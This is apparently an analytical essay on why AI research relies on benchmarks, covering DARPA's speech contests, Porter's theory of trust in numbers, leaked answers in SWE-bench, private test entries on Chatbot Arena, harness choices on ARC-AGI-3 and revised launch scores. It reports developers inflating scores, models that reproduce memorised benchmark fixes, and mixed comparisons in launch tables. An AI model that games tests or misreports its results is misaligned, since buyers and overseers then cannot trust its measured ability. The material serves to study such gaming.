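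Neither officials nor researchers had liked the idea of the contests. Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, quote officials who borrowed Pierce's joke to reply that you cannot turn water into gasoline, "no matter what you measure". Researchers complained that it was like being back in first grade, told exactly what to do and then tested over and over.

### The evidence for distrust

Porter's explanation fits best if outsiders were demanding proof when researchers adopted the number, as they were in speech recognition. Liberman writes that DARPA's main motive at first seems to have been "to persuade skeptics" that the new programme would avoid the glamour and deceit that Pierce had complained of. Orr and Kang describe the earlier loss of funding as a crisis of trust as well as money, and apply Porter's theory to what followed. Officials no longer had to take an engineer's word that the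 research was on track, and they could leave part of a difficult funding decision to a score. Campolo (2025), in *State-of-the-Art*, a commentary on benchmark culture, likewise compares the researchers to the Army Corps of Engineers, which adopted strict calculations only under political attack.

Wayne was in two of Porter's roles at once. He used scores to control experts whose judgement he did not want to rely on, like a ministry that sets targets for schools. He also had to defend his own spending to doubtful officials elsewhere in the government, as the Corps did. The scores helped him do both, and Liberman thinks their most important benefit may have been proof of gradual progress, which justified steady funding for decades before there was a product everybody wanted.

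DARPA had treated AI researchers very differently when it trusted them. J. C. R. Licklider, who ran its computing programme in the early 1960s, believed in funding "people, not projects", and in 1963 the agency gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $2.2 million with few conditions. This approach continued in other parts of AI well into the 1980s, when DARPA committed about $1 billion to advanced computing in response to a Japanese programme. According to an official history of that effort, cited by Koch and Peterson, managers often lacked the expertise to assess the work, so they watched speakers for nervousness and sweating, and watched how the other grantees reacted. The grantees kept a "code of silence" and avoided embarrassing one another.

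Within a single decade, the same agency judged much of AI by informal impressions but judged speech recognition by counting correct words. The strict test appeared in the part of the field with the worst reputation, as Porter would expect. However, this is only one comparison, and speech recognition was also easier to score than most of AI because anyone can check a transcript against what the speaker said.

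The dates fit a simple version of the theory less well. Pierce wrote his letter in 1969, and the first contest took place 18 years later. For most of that time, funders who distrusted speech researchers didn't pay them. DARPA backed one group of projects in the early 1970s, but *Evaluation and Assessment Techniques*, a survey of the field, calls DARPA's evaluation of them "non-comparative". Distrust produced a public number only once an official wanted to fund the work despite his doubts and had enough money to set the terms. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) attributes the spread of shared tasks to DARPA's authority and resources, which recalls the objection to Porter that strong institutions use numbers too.

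Accounts differ on whether the loss of confidence came before the benchmark. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), poor results in DARPA's 1987 test helped to bring on an "AI winter", a period in which funding for AI collapsed. That would make the benchmark a cause of distrust. Koch and Peterson put the loss of confidence first, and blame the winter on the failure of expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules to tasks such as medical diagnosis. Their order must be right for speech recognition, at least, because most of its funding had disappeared by 1970.

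Much of the testimony about DARPA's motives also comes from one man, Liberman, who has long directed the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes data for shared tasks. He and Cieri, with other colleagues, wrote *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing*, which describes DARPA's aim as imposing "additional rigor" on its programmes. He knew the people involved, but he was writing decades later about a method he admires. Koch and Peterson's interviews with former DARPA and NIST staff are a partial check, though these people too had helped to introduce the contests.

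### Benchmarks that nobody imposed

Researchers scored rival methods on the same data before Wayne's programme began. In the early 1960s several American laboratories were trying to make computers read handwritten letters and digits. Each tested its method on its own samples, so nobody could tell which was best. Two researchers at Bell Laboratories, Highleyman and Kamentsky, asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits, and stored the 1,800 characters on punched cards. When they tried a method whose inventors had reported 78.4% accuracy, it recognised only 19.6% of these characters.

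The inventors' method may have suited their own samples, or the new characters may have been harder, so that gap does not show that they had cheated. But the gap gave other laboratories good reason to ask for the cards, and Highleyman offered to mail a copy to anybody who paid for copying and postage. He called the collection an "unintended, incomplete" standard and hoped for a better one. One of the inventors, Bledsoe, later trained his method on the writing of 40 people and tested it on the other ten. Orr and Kang think this was probably the first recorded use of separate training and test data, now a basic rule of machine learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn from examples).

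No funder had demanded any of this. The laboratories wanted to compare methods, and could not while each used different data. The statistician David Donoho has made the most ambitious case for shared tests on these practical grounds. In 2017 he argued, in a passage Campolo quotes, that the fields where machine learning has succeeded are "essentially those fields" that applied the common-task method systematically. Shared tasks also make it easier for newcomers to take part, because somebody else has already defined the problem and collected the data.

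The correlation Donoho describes may exist partly because some problems are easy to score. A transcript is right or wrong, which makes it easy to run a contest and to train a program. Progress is also easiest to see where there is a benchmark. Still, benchmarks had enough practical advantages that researchers used them without being told to. Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM was comparing speech recognition methods on fixed data with automatic scoring well before Wayne's programme. In the mid-1980s Jelinek began sharing expensive resources, such as dictionaries and translated texts, with other groups to reduce his costs.

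Researchers elsewhere in AI reached similar conclusions at about the same time. *Workshop on the Evaluation of Natural Language Processing Systems*, the report of a meeting held in December 1988, says that groups working on language could often compare a system only with its own earlier versions. It gives the coming arrival of commercial products as a reason to do better, and does not mention suspicious funders. Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) similarly says that machine learning researchers themselves recognised the need for stricter comparisons. David Aha, then a graduate student, answered this need with a collection of datasets that anybody could download.

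Buyers of computers had used benchmarks even earlier. By the 1960s there were so many expensive and unfamiliar machines that customers wanted standard problems to run on each one, usually to time it. They did so partly out of distrust, since a manufacturer's own figures are a poor guide to its product. *More than Marketing?* (2024) notes that public bodies relied heavily on standard tests because they had to compare vendors fairly and thoroughly, while private firms might settle for cheaper and less rigorous methods. A company that buys the wrong computer loses its own money, but a public official who does so may also have to answer charges of favouritism, like Porter's official choosing a site for a dam.

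These cases suggest that distrust helped turn the benchmark into a target, although it was not needed to invent the benchmark. Highleyman's punched cards were a proxy, but hardly anything was at stake because nobody's grant depended on them. Sparck Jones (2001) draws much the same distinction in *Automatic language and information processing*. In her view, evaluation had mattered since research in the area began, but DARPA's programmes "raised the stakes substantially" by requiring it systematically over many years.

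Once the contests were running, researchers went further than DARPA had asked. People who had objected to two official tests a year began testing their systems every hour on data they had set aside, and some groups joined without receiving any DARPA money. Liberman later compared the cycle of training and testing to a gambling game and called it addictive. Campolo thinks Porter's account is not enough to explain this. It can explain why outsiders impose a number on people too weak to refuse it, but not why those people come to enjoy it. Immediate feedback explains that better, since a researcher who changes part of a program in the morning can know by lunchtime whether it helped, without waiting a year for reviewers to argue about it.

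### ImageNet and the lack of theory

By the 1990s benchmarks had spread to document search, computer vision and most other parts of machine learning. Companies also began to sponsor contests. In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental firm, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own program. It released 100 million ratings but withheld others so that contestants could not tailor their programs to the final test. Around 40,000 teams entered.

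Netflix knew nothing about most of the contestants, but any hobbyist with a better program could prove it was better through the score. This is the strongest practical argument for a public score. The improved score was of little use to the company, however. The winning entry of 2009 combined 104 algorithms, and Netflix never used it because its engineers thought the extra accuracy would not justify the work of installing it. By then the company was also streaming films and could observe what people watched, which made predicting star ratings less important.

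The most influential contest of this period used ImageNet, a collection of well over a million photographs, each labelled with the objects in it. Every year from 2010 to 2017, researchers competed to identify the objects automatically. A neural network called AlexNet won in 2012, with an error rate about 10 percentage points lower than its nearest rival's. Neural networks are programs made of many simple units, joined by connections whose strengths adjust during training, and most researchers had lost interest in them by then. AlexNet's design was close to one from 1989. The main change was that its makers used graphics chips to train a far larger version, with 60 million adjustable numbers instead of about 10,000.

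Koch and Peterson counted 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018 and found that work on neural networks grew rapidly from 2013, while work on other methods stagnated. As in 1987, a public score had forced experts to take seriously an approach that many of them looked down on. Both stories involve distrust, but here it was among researchers. The score helped researchers with little standing against those with more, whereas in most of Porter's cases the use of numbers took freedom away from the weaker experts.

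Koch and Peterson put more weight on the field's lack of an agreed theory. The founders of AI could not agree on what intelligence was, or on whether a good program should imitate the brain, imitate human reasoning or follow formal logic. Their followers argued for decades because they had no way to settle these disputes. Counting correct words settled at least one question, and people who disagreed about everything else could accept the result.

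This explanation also fits what happened later. In the 1990s and 2000s, machine learning researchers had mathematical theories about how accurately a program could learn from limited data. Reviewers valued simplicity and efficiency as well as accuracy, and papers often graphed how quickly a program improved as it saw more examples. Large neural networks did not fit these theories well. After 2012, tables of benchmark scores largely replaced the graphs. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, told Koch and Peterson, "We don't really have theory", and said that one system is better than another if it can do more, which takes a benchmark to establish.

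Reliance on benchmarks grew in the 2010s, when companies were investing heavily in AI. If distrustful funders were the main cause, it should have eased. The lack of theory better explains that decade, though cheap computing power and the habits of a fast-growing field probably contributed too. The two explanations also overlap. Porter's high-energy physicists, who decide whom to believe largely from personal knowledge, belong to a small community with a strong shared theory, and AI researchers in the 2010s had neither.

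### Who has to be convinced now

As the cost of training rose, companies replaced the government as the main sponsors of AI research. In 2022 the US government spent about $6 billion on it, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion. Kenneth Church, who helped revive statistical methods in the 1980s and later ran language research at the Chinese company Baidu, told Koch and Peterson that "NIST no longer matters".

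A developer today has to convince several groups of people, few of whom can judge a model by reading its code. Customers have to choose among products that change every few months, and firms often consult public rankings to do so. One of the best known, Chatbot Arena, began as a university project and became a company in 2025. Investors need a sign that a developer is ahead of its rivals. Reviewers at academic conferences want evidence that a new method beats existing ones. Regulators have begun to use scores too. The European Union's AI Act mentions benchmarks among the tools for deciding which general-purpose models are capable enough to need additional rules.

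When Google introduced its first Gemini models in 2023, it tested them on more than 50 benchmarks and reported the best results so far on 30 of them. Orr and Kang find it ironic that companies now use benchmarks to generate "hype, interest, and investment", since DARPA had adopted them to protect against glamour.

Commercial competition might be enough to explain the turn to benchmarks, since firms that sell similar products have always tried to appear better than one another, whether or not anybody distrusted them. But a firm's boast is useful only if buyers cannot easily check it or find it more believable than plain advertising. People can compare two brands of coffee by tasting them, so they have little use for a published ranking. Competition gives sellers a reason to publish scores, which buyers care about because the product is hard to judge.

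As in the earlier model of the official and the schools, we could not tell from heavy gaming of AI benchmarks whether competition or distrust caused it. Better evidence would be how much buyers rely on scores, and whether buyers with a trusted adviser rely on them less.

Researchers keep writing harder benchmarks because a test can no longer separate models once most of them score close to the maximum. In the late 2010s, for example, they followed GLUE, a set of language tasks, with SuperGLUE. They also need new tests for new abilities, since a transcription contest can't measure how well a model writes software. These practical reasons explain why there are so many benchmarks, but not why a few carry so much authority.

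Counting benchmarks cannot settle the matter either. Ott and colleagues (2022) mapped how the best scores on a large number of benchmarks changed over time, and found that some rose steadily, some levelled off, and some stagnated before rising again. They also found that many benchmarks never come into wide use, which every explanation predicts. Outsiders who distrust developers will want the few scores they have heard of, researchers who want to compare methods must agree on a common test, and companies will advertise results on the tests their rivals use.

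Habit alone could also produce reliance on benchmarks. Orr and Kang describe how a team may pick a dataset because it is convenient. If the team's paper becomes well known, later researchers have to use the same dataset to show that they have done better. The dataset comes to look like a rigorous standard mainly because so many people have used it. To find out why a benchmark matters, one would have to ask the people who rely on it.

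### How eight researchers chose their models

For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers, recruited through the University of Waterloo in Canada and then through personal contacts. Five were doctoral students, one was a master's student and two had recently finished their doctorates. Three worked on language processing, two on how people interact with computers, two on computer systems and privacy, and one in another area. The interviews lasted 30 to 45 minutes each and covered how the researchers had last chosen a language model, whether a leaderboard had ever influenced their decisions, and which rankings they trusted.

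All eight participants were sceptical of leaderboards. Seven knew that a company could tune a model to a fixed benchmark, and five worried that people could manipulate the votes on sites like Chatbot Arena. Sadeghi and colleagues conclude that all eight still used leaderboards as rough guides, which is the paradox in their paper's title. One participant described a ranking as "like a prior to somehow limit my search space", meaning a starting guess that narrows down which models to try.

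Their own counts do not support such a broad conclusion. Five of the eight knew little or nothing about leaderboards before the study, and only three described using one to narrow down their options. The paradox therefore seems to apply to the minority who knew leaderboards well. The interviewer also showed everyone examples of the two main kinds of leaderboard. All eight preferred the kind based on users' votes to the kind based on fixed tests, but some may have formed this opinion during the interview.

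Instead, seven of the eight participants chose models mainly on the advice of colleagues and others they knew, and one put the share of choices made this way at 90%. Another said, "I trust peers even more than third-party companies, and then the company." Participants also tried models on their own tasks, and often stayed with one that was good enough. Cost mattered to most of them, and seven wanted leaderboards to show it.

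This partly fits Porter's account. Among researchers who know one another, personal judgement counts for more than a public number, as it does among the physicists he describes. The number matters when the same researchers face strangers. All three who worked on language processing said that reviewers, who are usually anonymous, expect a comparison with the best existing models. One complained that reviewers had asked for larger models than a university could afford to run. *On Tables with Numbers, with Numbers* (Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis, 2025) criticises the same field for its "growing obsession" with such comparisons.

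The two researchers on systems and privacy felt no such pressure, because their reviewers look for proofs, for example that nobody can recover a person's data. This fits the explanation that AI researchers turned to benchmarks because they lacked theory at least as well as it fits the explanation that trust was low. The reviewers in systems and privacy are strangers too, but they can check a proof, which is better evidence than a score.

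Other parts of the study do not fit Porter. The participants distrusted developers, but they also distrusted the numbers and so did not defer to them. They could turn to their friends and their own tests, and they kept the right to overrule any ranking, a right that mechanical objectivity requires people to give up. They resemble the official in the model who has a trusted expert and can therefore give a gameable score little weight.

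Eight people are far too few to establish how common any of this is. Even in a random sample, seven out of eight would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 47% to nearly 100%. Sadeghi and colleagues did not sample at random, and some participants knew the interviewer, a master's student who regularly used leaderboards and coded all the transcripts himself. The comparisons between fields rest on two or three people each.

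More importantly, all eight were choosing tools for their own research. A student who picks a poor model can switch to another the next day without having to explain the choice to anyone. Porter's theory is mainly about people who must justify a choice to others, such as a government department buying a model for thousands of staff, or a fund manager investing other people's savings. If the theory holds for AI, such people should rely on public scores much more than these eight did, even if they have the same doubts about the scores.

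## How do AI developers raise a score without raising ability?

A company can deliberately tune a model to a fixed benchmark, as most of the researchers in that study knew. A model can also learn a benchmark's answers by accident, because developers train models on much of the public internet, where the questions and answers often end up. This happened with SWE-bench Verified, a programming test that OpenAI introduced in August 2024 and abandoned in February 2026.

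### Leaked answers in a programming test

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, consists of problems that people reported in 12 open-source software projects and that programmers then fixed. For each problem, a model receives the report and the code from before the fix. It has to change the code to pass a set of tests it cannot see.

Some of the tests in SWE-bench rejected correct solutions, and some of its issue reports were too vague to act on. OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the company wanted a more reliable test of whether models can solve real software problems, which it also needed to know for its safety policy.

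The stakes soon rose as developers put their scores in launch announcements and sales presentations. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a survey of 100 heads of information technology, which found that external benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. This fits Porter's theory, since these buyers usually have to justify their choices, but the survey can't show that distrust is why they use the scores.

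By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the test were responsible, OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of these problems had serious faults.

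In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required a detail that the report did not mention. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a working solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behavior beyond what the report described. One report described a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three, because the programmer who wrote the original fix had dealt with all three together. Another 5.1% of the problems had other faults.

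A model that solved every problem in the benchmark except the 82 faulty ones would score about 84%. The best models were already close to that. The rest of the benchmark probably has a lower rate of faults, since OpenAI chose to audit the problems that were hardest for o3.

OpenAI also found that models had already learned some of the answers. Its GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One problem's tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the report did not clearly specify. The model wrote in its reasoning that a setting of that name had probably arrived in about version 4.1 of the software, a fact that appears in the published release notes. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the rise in the best score over the previous six months. GPT-5.2 may have solved some of them by guessing well, but OpenAI did not work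 out how many.

The faulty tests made leaked fixes more valuable. A programmer who has never seen the official fix can't know which name the tests require, but a model trained on the fix may use the right name anyway. Passing such a problem is therefore better evidence that the model has seen the fix than that it is skilled.

OpenAI looked for leaks in its own and other companies' models by having GPT-5 question three models about every problem, varying its approach over 15 turns. GPT-5.2 reproduced one official fix from a fragment of the report. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment in the code word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave the details of a third fix, including the line numbers, from little more than the problem's ID. These are the most striking results of a deliberate search, so they show that each model had seen some of the answers, but not how many or how much this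 had raised its score.

The answers could have ended up in the training data without anyone cheating. The 12 projects are public and useful for teaching a model to write code, so a developer would have had to make an effort to keep the answers out. But developers kept advertising their scores after they noticed the problem. Ganhotra quotes launch announcements in which OpenAI and Anthropic printed their scores and acknowledged signs of memorisation in footnotes.

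Some observers suspect OpenAI's motives. Reiter, in *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed*, thinks the company may have revised the original SWE-bench to suit its own models best. He adds that an outsider who ran the new version on OpenAI's o1 model got a much lower score than OpenAI had published. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests that OpenAI may also have had something to gain from retiring the benchmark, since leaks can make rival models look better than they are. Neither source has direct evidence of such a motive, and the leaks made OpenAI's own model look as bad as anyone's. However, outsiders can't check the 59.4% figure because, as Ganhotra complains, OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each problem.

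Leaks inflated the scores, but nobody has measured by how much or shown that a developer trained on the answers on purpose. Even so, anyone who advertised a score while knowing about the leaks helped mislead buyers.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, in which it had found fewer leaks. The best score on that test's 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI audited this test too, estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken, and withdrew its recommendation (OpenAI, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*).

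A score of 80.3% looks odd beside that estimate. The audit's lower count was 200 broken problems, which leaves 531 sound ones. A model that scores 80.3% has passed 587 of the 731 problems, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. About 30 of the 200 had tests so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass. Most of the others required something the instructions had left out or got wrong. A model can meet such a requirement by luck, by guessing well from the surrounding code, or by having seen the answer.

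### Private entries on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types any question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, so there are no fixed answers to leak. The site's operator turns the votes into a score for each model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. If one model leads another by 100 points, voters should prefer it about 64% of the time.

Developers can also enter unreleased models under code names, see the results privately and then decide what to release. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of two million votes with a sample of contests collected from the site between January and March 2025. In the sample, they identified 10 private versions from Google and 27 from Meta, which Meta tested shortly before releasing Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images.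 None of the private entries came from universities.

By the earlier calculation, luck alone puts the best of 27 versions about 2 standard deviations too high, but the size of this gain in points is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated a developer whose versions averaged 1,200 points. They report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. These can't both be right, since more versions should bring a larger gain. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by LMArena, the company that runs the site, raises the more basic objection that the simulated gain depends on how widely the versions differ, and that the researchers chose this spread arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points for a developer that tests 50 versions with 3,000 votes. A lead of 11 points means winning less than 52% of the time,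 and LMArena says that even this fades as new visitors vote.

Singh and colleagues also tried it on the real site. They entered two copies of the same model without telling the operator that they were identical. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models in between. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that can publish either score will publish the higher one.

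Those margins of error, about 21 points in each direction, allow a rough estimate that does not depend on the simulation. If they are the usual 95% margins, the best of 27 identical entries would score about 22 points too high on average. LMArena's estimate is half that, probably because it assumed more votes for each version. The simulation's estimates are more than double the 22 points.

The researchers also entered two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them. Part of that gap is probably a real difference in how much visitors liked the two versions, and new votes won't erase that part. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But visitors' votes are a proxy, and the version they like best isn't necessarily the most accurate or useful.

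A developer with many entries also sees more of the questions that visitors ask, and can train on them. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data. To test the effect of training on such data, they trained one model on several mixtures. When they raised the share of Arena data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions in the style of the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that an AI model judges ArenaHard, so the experiment can't show how much a score from human voters would rise. Singh and colleagues point out that the two rankings have a correlation of 98.6%, but this is weaker support than it seems, because the correlation may not hold for a model trained specially for one of the tests.

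Part of the dispute is only about definitions. LMArena rejected the researchers' claim that open models accounted for 8.8% of the site, and gave a figure of 40.9%. The researchers had counted only models whose makers publish everything about them. Their figure rises to 38.6% if it includes models that anyone can download but whose makers keep the training data or methods private.

The disagreement about fairness is more serious. LMArena says that it has published its policy on unreleased models since March 2024 and that every developer may enter as many as the site has room for. Most of the researchers work at Cohere, a smaller competitor of Google and Meta, and they say they learned that others were testing many versions only after they questioned LMArena in late 2024. LMArena answers that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, more than for OpenAI, though some of those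 were part of the researchers' experiment. If only a few developers knew how many models they could test, the policy favoured them even if LMArena would have let anyone do the same.

In May 2025 LMArena updated its policy to state that all developers may test several versions before release. If a developer tested more than 10 at once, LMArena labels the score "provisional" until it has collected 2,000 new votes after the release. LMArena also promised to list the models it retires and to publish all the votes behind its rankings. It did not adopt the researchers' main proposal, to publish every private score, or their suggested limit of about three private versions at a time. A developer can therefore still test 10 versions without the label, which brings about three-quarters of the gain from luck that testing 27 would.

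Developers can fairly enter many versions of a product to find the best one, but publishing the winner's score without saying how many they entered is gaming. It is probably a mild form of gaming once enough new people have voted.

The version of Llama 4 that topped the leaderboard in the spring of 2025 was not the one Meta released, as the programmer Simon Willison noted soon afterwards. He called the leaderboard operator's response a "pseudo-apology". Meta denied that it had artificially boosted its results in this way. But *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026), an article in Fortune, reports that Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said the company had "fudged" them. This is the clearest case of gaming in this section, because anyone who picked Llama 4 for its rank got a different model from the one that had earned it.

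The tested version of a model can also differ from the released one for innocent reasons. An early version of OpenAI's o3 scored a record 75.7% on a reasoning test run by ARC Prize, a non-profit organisation. OpenAI later confirmed that the o3 it released was a different version. ARC Prize added a notice to its report, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, and planned to test the released version, so readers could learn that the original score might not apply to it.

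### Two harnesses for one model

ARC Prize's newest test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple two-dimensional games without instructions. A model has to discover by trial what its moves do and what counts as winning. It scores 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the median person who completed that level. Few people would manage this on every level, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

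When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize published two results for it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features. The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

The second harness, which is provider-specific, changes what the model can remember between moves. Before each move, a model like Astra writes out private reasoning about the game. The standard harness discards this reasoning after the move and keeps only the record of play and any notes the model made. When the record gets too long, the standard harness deletes the oldest part, according to OpenAI's description in July. The provider-specific harness keeps the private reasoning and summarises a long record instead of cutting it off. Neither harness gives the model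 any information about how to win.

OpenAI had argued for the change that July, after Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, officially scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that switching on the two settings raised Sol's score on the public set of games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text it produced to a sixth. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, and ChatGPT keeps that reasoning for them. Without it, Sol had to work out each game again from scratch at every move.

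The results for Astra support this argument. With OpenAI's provider-specific harness, it scored 96.7% even when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to "none", far above its best result with the standard harness. On games it solved with both harnesses, it was about 3.7 times faster with OpenAI's and used about half as many tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so a harness that keeps a model's reasoning arguably makes the comparison with people fairer.

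ARC Prize had good reasons for a plain harness, though. It wants to compare every model through the same minimal interface, which it expects a truly general AI to cope with. It also wants to test the model rather than the ingenuity of whoever builds the software around it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness, but 0% on an unfamiliar one.

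An elaborate harness can raise a model's score a great deal without changing the model. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a computer program, check the program against what happened and use it to plan their moves. Sol scored 95.35% on the public games. The researchers also gave Sol a second try, at a higher setting, at every game on which it had scored below 80 and kept the better result, so the 95.35% partly reflects selection as well as the new method.

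After OpenAI's July post, François Chollet, who designed the test and co-founded ARC Prize, ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepted general settings that all of a company's customers can use, as long as "the settings and the cost are clearly reported". The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him as admitting "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings. Using one plain interface for everybody may not be neutral either. The same article mentions a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had.

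OpenAI's two settings pass Chollet's test. They are documented features that any programmer can switch on, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges despite its title. The 99.9% is more useful to a business that plans to use Astra with those features, while the 62.7% is more useful to someone who wants to know how well it performs with a bare interface. Publishing the higher figure was a fair measurement choice.

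The results table in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists Astra's 99.9% in the same row as 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Opus 5. Astra's score came from the provider-specific harness and Sol's from the standard one, so the gap between them reflects both a better model and a better harness. With the standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%.

OpenAI disclosed Astra's harness in a footnote. A reader in kibae's Hacker News thread *GPT-6 Astra* called the table extremely misleading and quoted the launch-day page as also estimating that Sol would score roughly 30% with the same harness. Many people saw only the table, and TNW admits that its launch coverage repeated the comparison without mentioning the harness.

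We can use that estimate to divide the 92-point gap between the model and the harness. If we change the model first, it accounts for 55 points and the harness for 37. If we change the harness first, it accounts for about 22 points and the model for about 70. The split depends on the order because the second harness raises Astra's score more than Sol's. In either order, most of the improvement came from the model, so TNW's title is misleading too.

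ARC Prize now labels the two kinds of result and reports them separately under its testing policy. In December 2026, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100%, again only with the provider-specific harness.

Mixed comparisons like OpenAI's are common. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) examined the tables that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published with new models in a single week of September 2026. The companies had taken many of their rivals' scores from public leaderboards or from one another's announcements. On AutomationBench, Opus 5 scored 26.9% in Anthropic's table but 50.3% in Meta's. Quoting a published score is fine if the test conditions match, but a company may try many settings for its own new model and set the best result beside a rival's score from an older or less careful test.

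### Scores that changed after publication

OpenAI published its announcement of Astra shortly after 2 p.m. on 3 September 2026, withdrew it, and republished it later that afternoon with different numbers. Forlini found the differences by comparing archived copies of the page. The table compares her findings with a copy from 5 September.

| Model and test | First version | Revised to | Copy from 5 September |
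|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Sol, hallucination (lower is better) | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Anthropic's Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78%, then 83% | 87.8% |
| Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5%, then 83% | 83% |
| Sol, ExploitBench (June–August 2026) | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
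| Opus 5, HealthBench Professional | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| Astra, coding | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |

The first revisions to the hallucination and mathematics scores made Astra look better. Its hallucination rate halved, and its rivals' scores fell on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, while Astra's stayed at 97.6%. Other changes made it look worse by comparison. Anthropic's models gained on HealthBench Professional, a medical test, and Sol's score doubled on the version of ExploitBench that uses recent software flaws, where Astra scored 39%.

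OpenAI told Fortune that most test scores vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. It said it had made the changes to give its best estimate of how the available models perform. The tests are small, which makes this explanation more believable. The FrontierMath percentages are almost exactly what a test of 41 problems would produce, and if that is its size, Fable 5.1's fall of nearly 10 points came from four answers. The recent ExploitBench has 20 software flaws, so Sol doubled its score by succeeding on roughly one more of them.

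But noise does not explain why OpenAI replaced one figure with another, and the company's reasons were not always consistent. It told Fortune that it might restore Sol's 5.5% because the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy, which suggests that 11.5% was too high. The later copy restores the 5.5%, but a footnote implies that this figure is too low, describing it as an artefact of a step limit that real customers would not face.

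Before publication, OpenAI raised Astra's reported ARC-AGI-3 score by 1.3 points, from 98.6% in a draft sent to journalists to 99.9% on the published page. It had probably just switched to the best of six results. In ARC Prize's tests with the provider-specific harness, Astra scored 98.6% at its maximum reasoning effort and 99.9% at a lower setting, and OpenAI's page states that it reports the highest score at any effort. This is a small, openly declared case of the selection that Meta practised on Chatbot Arena.

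The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that a company can quickly rerun its tests under different conditions and that better numbers help its marketing. The practice is called "benchmaxxing". They also complained that OpenAI's technical documentation did not even give the number of questions in the hallucination test. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell whether a change from 4.2% to 2% is noise. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was less suspicious. He said scores often change in the last hours before a launch because the model, its settings and the grading are still changing, but he wants companies to say what they altered.

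It is unclear whether OpenAI chose its revisions to flatter Astra. It told Fortune that it had withdrawn the page because of a software bug, then because of an internet outage, and finally that it could not disclose the real reason but that it had nothing to do with the scores. By 5 September OpenAI had reversed the changes that helped Astra most, which is consistent with their being hurried mistakes. But people who read the page on the first evening saw Astra leading Fable 5.1 by nearly 20 points in mathematics, twice its lead in the later copy.

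## How do AI models themselves exploit a test?

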